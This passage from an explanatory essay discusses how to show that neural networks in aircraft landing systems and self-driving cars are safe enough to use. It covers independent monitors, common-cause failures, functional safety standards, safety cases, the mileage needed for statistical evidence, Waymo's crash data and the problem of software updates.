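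With a poorer satellite receiver, accurate only to 9 m, the harmless differences would reach 13 m and the dangerous ones could be as small as 11 m, so no limit would separate them. The monitor can be simpler than the network, but it must be accurate enough to detect dangerous errors.

The monitor also has to act in time. An aeroplane descending at 3.5 m a second loses about 12 m if the monitor takes half a second to decide and the aeroplane takes another three seconds to stop descending. Below that height, the aeroplane will hit the ground even if the monitor detects the error. The operational design domain therefore has to end higher up, say at 60 m, where the pilots must see the runway for themselves or abandon the landing.

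The remaining cases are less obvious:

| Situation | What the monitor has to do |
|---|---|
| The network gives a wrong distance | Compare it with the satellite position |
| The network stops answering, or repeats an old answer | Check that each estimate is recent |
| The satellite signal is lost | Disconnect the network, since nothing is checking it |
| The aeroplane leaves its permitted conditions | Disconnect, if the condition is one the monitor can measure |

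The monitor is weakest on glare from a wet runway. It can measure height and crosswind directly, but it can measure glare only by its effect on the network's answers.

Now suppose that the network makes a dangerous error on one approach in 1,000, and that the monitor or the backup fails to deal with one such error in 100,000. If these failures are independent, the chance of an uncorrected error on an approach is

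0.001 × 0.00001 = 10⁻⁸.

The old argument applies fully to the monitor and the backup. They are small conventional programs with written requirements, and a team can develop them to Level A. ARP4754, aviation's guidance on system development, allows one of two independent parts to be at Level A and the other at Level C when only a failure of both would be catastrophic. A network capped at Level C might therefore still be used in the most critical functions if it is paired with an independent conventional component.

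According to Morikawa and Matsubara, the functional safety standards let engineers treat the network in such a design as unrelated to safety only if they show that the network and the monitor are sufficiently independent. Engineers must also analyse and remove any causes that could disable both together and any ways a failure in one could spread to the other.

The label "unrelated to safety" is convenient, but the chance of an uncorrected error depends on the network's error rate as well as on how often the monitor fails. If a retrained network makes dangerous errors on one approach in 100, that chance rises tenfold, to 10⁻⁷, even if the monitor is unchanged. Someone still has to measure the network's error rate and keep it within the figure assumed in the calculation. False alarms also add a small risk, because each one causes a needless climb away from the runway. If the monitor wrongly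 disconnects the network on one approach in 500, an airline with 1,000 approaches a day will have about two such climbs every day.

### Blind spots in common

Multiplying the failure probabilities of the network and the monitor assumes that they fail independently, the same assumption that failed for separately written programs. It can also fail here if both rely on the same satellite position, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the network's software uses that position to decide which part of the camera image to search, and interference shifts it 100 m to the side, where a taxiway runs parallel to the runway. The software searches that part of the image, and the network detects a long strip of tarmac and reports that the aeroplane is centred on it. The monitor uses the same wrong position, so it does not detect the error.

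If this happens on one approach in a million, the total is

10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

a hundred times worse than the calculation promised, and a better monitor program would not help. The designers can remove this particular link by giving the monitor a position from another source, such as a radio beam on the ground. Critics of monitored designs can fairly answer that somebody had to think of it first.

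Defenders reasonably reply that although two networks trained on similar images may share weaknesses that nobody can list, a camera and a radio beam fail for physical reasons that engineers understand quite well. Darkness, for example, does not affect a radio beam the way it affects a camera. Engineers already do the same analysis for two valves on two pipes, and where it is possible, it gives much better grounds for independence than comparing two networks. On the road, this analysis is often not possible. In the Philadelphia crash, the car's radar probably detected the stopped vehicle, but too late to help.

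Many designs use a person as the backup. EASA warns in its conference paper that "simply placing a human" in the loop is not enough, and asks how alerts, training and overrides will work in both normal and abnormal conditions. The driver in Philadelphia was formally the backup too. Engineers can't look up a distracted driver's response time as they can a monitor's.

EASA applies similar reasoning to AI tools that companies use in their own safety work, for instance to sort maintenance reports. A tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, because people are then trusting the check rather than the tool. If people rely on the output without checking it, the company has to qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

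### Standards for industrial systems

Industries outside aviation can sort these designs using ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI published in January 2024. It grades each use of AI by how closely it is tied to the safety function, from level A, where the AI is part of that function, to level D, where the AI is kept separate and cannot affect it. The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assure Class I with existing standards. Class II also requires other methods, which are available, while Class III has no known methods that would be sufficient.

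The network in the landing example would arguably be at level C, which is for AI that lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, because the network's errors determine how often the monitor has to act. A pedestrian detector that alone determines whether a car brakes would be at level A. The grading gives designers a reason to move a network away from level A if they can, as the landing system does by using a monitor.

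A technical report is only informative, so nobody can be assessed against it. The same committees therefore started a three-part specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to add requirements, guidance and examples. It was still in draft in 2025.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has one line on artificial intelligence, in a table of software techniques, where it is not recommended for correcting faults at SIL 2 and above. The line dates from a time when people imagined programs that would repair or rearrange themselves while running, which a runway detector with frozen parameters does not do. Morikawa and Matsubara nevertheless believe that the current functional safety standards rule out several things a network needs, including a safety requirement with a stated probability of not being met. If they are right, the obstacle is the premise that software is not assigned a probability of failure, and freezing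 a network's parameters does not remove it. The IEC has been preparing a third edition of the standard.

### Safety cases that service data can contradict

Developers of automated driving need other evidence for the parts that no monitor can check. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. They also attach safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show if a claim were false.

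For example, a company might claim that its car fails to notice a stopped vehicle in good time no more than once in 100,000 encounters. The car's recordings can reveal such misses afterwards, because the vehicle comes into plain view as the car gets closer. If the company finds five misses in the first 100,000 encounters, the claim is almost certainly wrong, because with a true rate of one in 100,000, the chance of five or more is about 0.4%. The company then has to correct the car or the argument, even though nobody has crashed yet.

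This approach gives up much of the deterministic view, in which confidence comes from work done before release and a failure in service shows that the work was deficient. The developers instead expect some of their claims to be wrong and arrange to find out early. However, a company can only count the misses it recognises. If the software that searches the recordings has the same blind spot as the software that drives the car, the indicator will stay low despite the misses.

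United Nations rules, which many countries outside the United States apply to new cars, are changing in a similar way. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. The approving authority tests the car and audits how the manufacturer manages safety, and the car must record when the system is in control. The UN has since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving, based on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer and reports from vehicles in service.

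### How many miles are enough

Driving records could in principle show directly how often automated cars crash. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, calculates how many miles this would take, using American averages of 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

| What the company wants to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed, deaths | Miles needed, injuries |
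|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The true rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

The first row uses the failure-free formula again, with miles in place of tests. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. This arithmetic strongly supports Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that test driving alone could not establish safety before release.

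Companies have since put many more than a hundred cars on the road. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel by January 2025. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers on ordinary streets in the same areas, excluding motorways. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. The company has since published similar results for 127 million miles, up to September 2025.

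These large differences do not conflict with the RAND figures, because injuries are much more common than deaths and an 85% reduction takes far fewer miles to demonstrate than a 20% reduction.

The study has limits. Waymo employees wrote it. Human drivers do not report every crash, so the study had to use estimates of the missing ones, though this matters less for serious injuries than for minor crashes. The results apply to the streets and weather of a few cities, most of them warm. They also provide little evidence about deaths. At the national average rate, human drivers would have caused about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 54% chance of causing none.

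Even so, this is the kind of evidence that defenders of the deterministic view said nobody could have for software. The figure covers the whole service, since the network, the sensors, the maps and the company's remote staff all contribute to the result. It is more useful to a city deciding whether to admit the cars than a figure for the learned component alone would be.

### Before the first mile and after the next update

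Collecting service data exposes people to risk. Companies reduce this risk by running a network in "shadow mode", where it receives the camera images and gives its answers but a person or an older system stays in control. If 1,000 airliners each making four approaches a day ran the runway detector in shadow mode, they would record 1.46 million approaches in a year. If the detector made no dangerous errors in that time, the airlines could claim with 95% confidence that its dangerous error rate is below about two per million approaches.

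Shadow-mode results would be strong evidence before the first landing that relied on the network, but they would include few images from off-centre positions, because the pilots keep the aeroplane near the centreline. Once the network is steering, a small error moves the aeroplane, so the next image comes from a slightly unusual position, and the network may do worse on it. Developers can add simulated approaches from such positions. They can also begin with a few aircraft, in good weather, with pilots ready to take over, and widen the operational design domain as the record grows. These measures do not remove the risk of first use, but they expose fewer people to it while the uncertainty is greatest.

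Updates are harder to deal with. Statistically, a changed program counts as a new one, and even a small retraining can alter any of a network's answers. If a company released new driving software every six weeks and wanted each version to complete the 275 million miles by itself, it would need about 11,000 cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour, since a thousand such cars cover 4.2 million miles a week. Each version would finish its test just as the next one replaced it. The Waymo record also combines the miles of many versions.

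The company can reply that its updates mostly improve the software, and a crash rate that stays low through many updates supports this. That record is evidence about how the company develops software, much as airliners' service record is evidence about DO-178C. But relying on it assumes that the next update will be like the earlier ones, and a single bad release could reach every car overnight.

A better way to check whether the old version's record applies to the new one is to run both on the same recordings and compare their decisions. If they made the same decision everywhere, the old record would carry over. If they differed once in 10,000 miles and, in the worst case, every difference led to a death, the death rate could rise by one per 10,000 miles, about 9,000 times the human rate. The comparison therefore isn't useful until people review the differences and decide which are dangerous,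 and a record of 56.7 million miles would contain about 5,700 of them. The recordings also can't show how other drivers would have reacted to the new version's choices, so engineers will have to use simulation for some of those cases.
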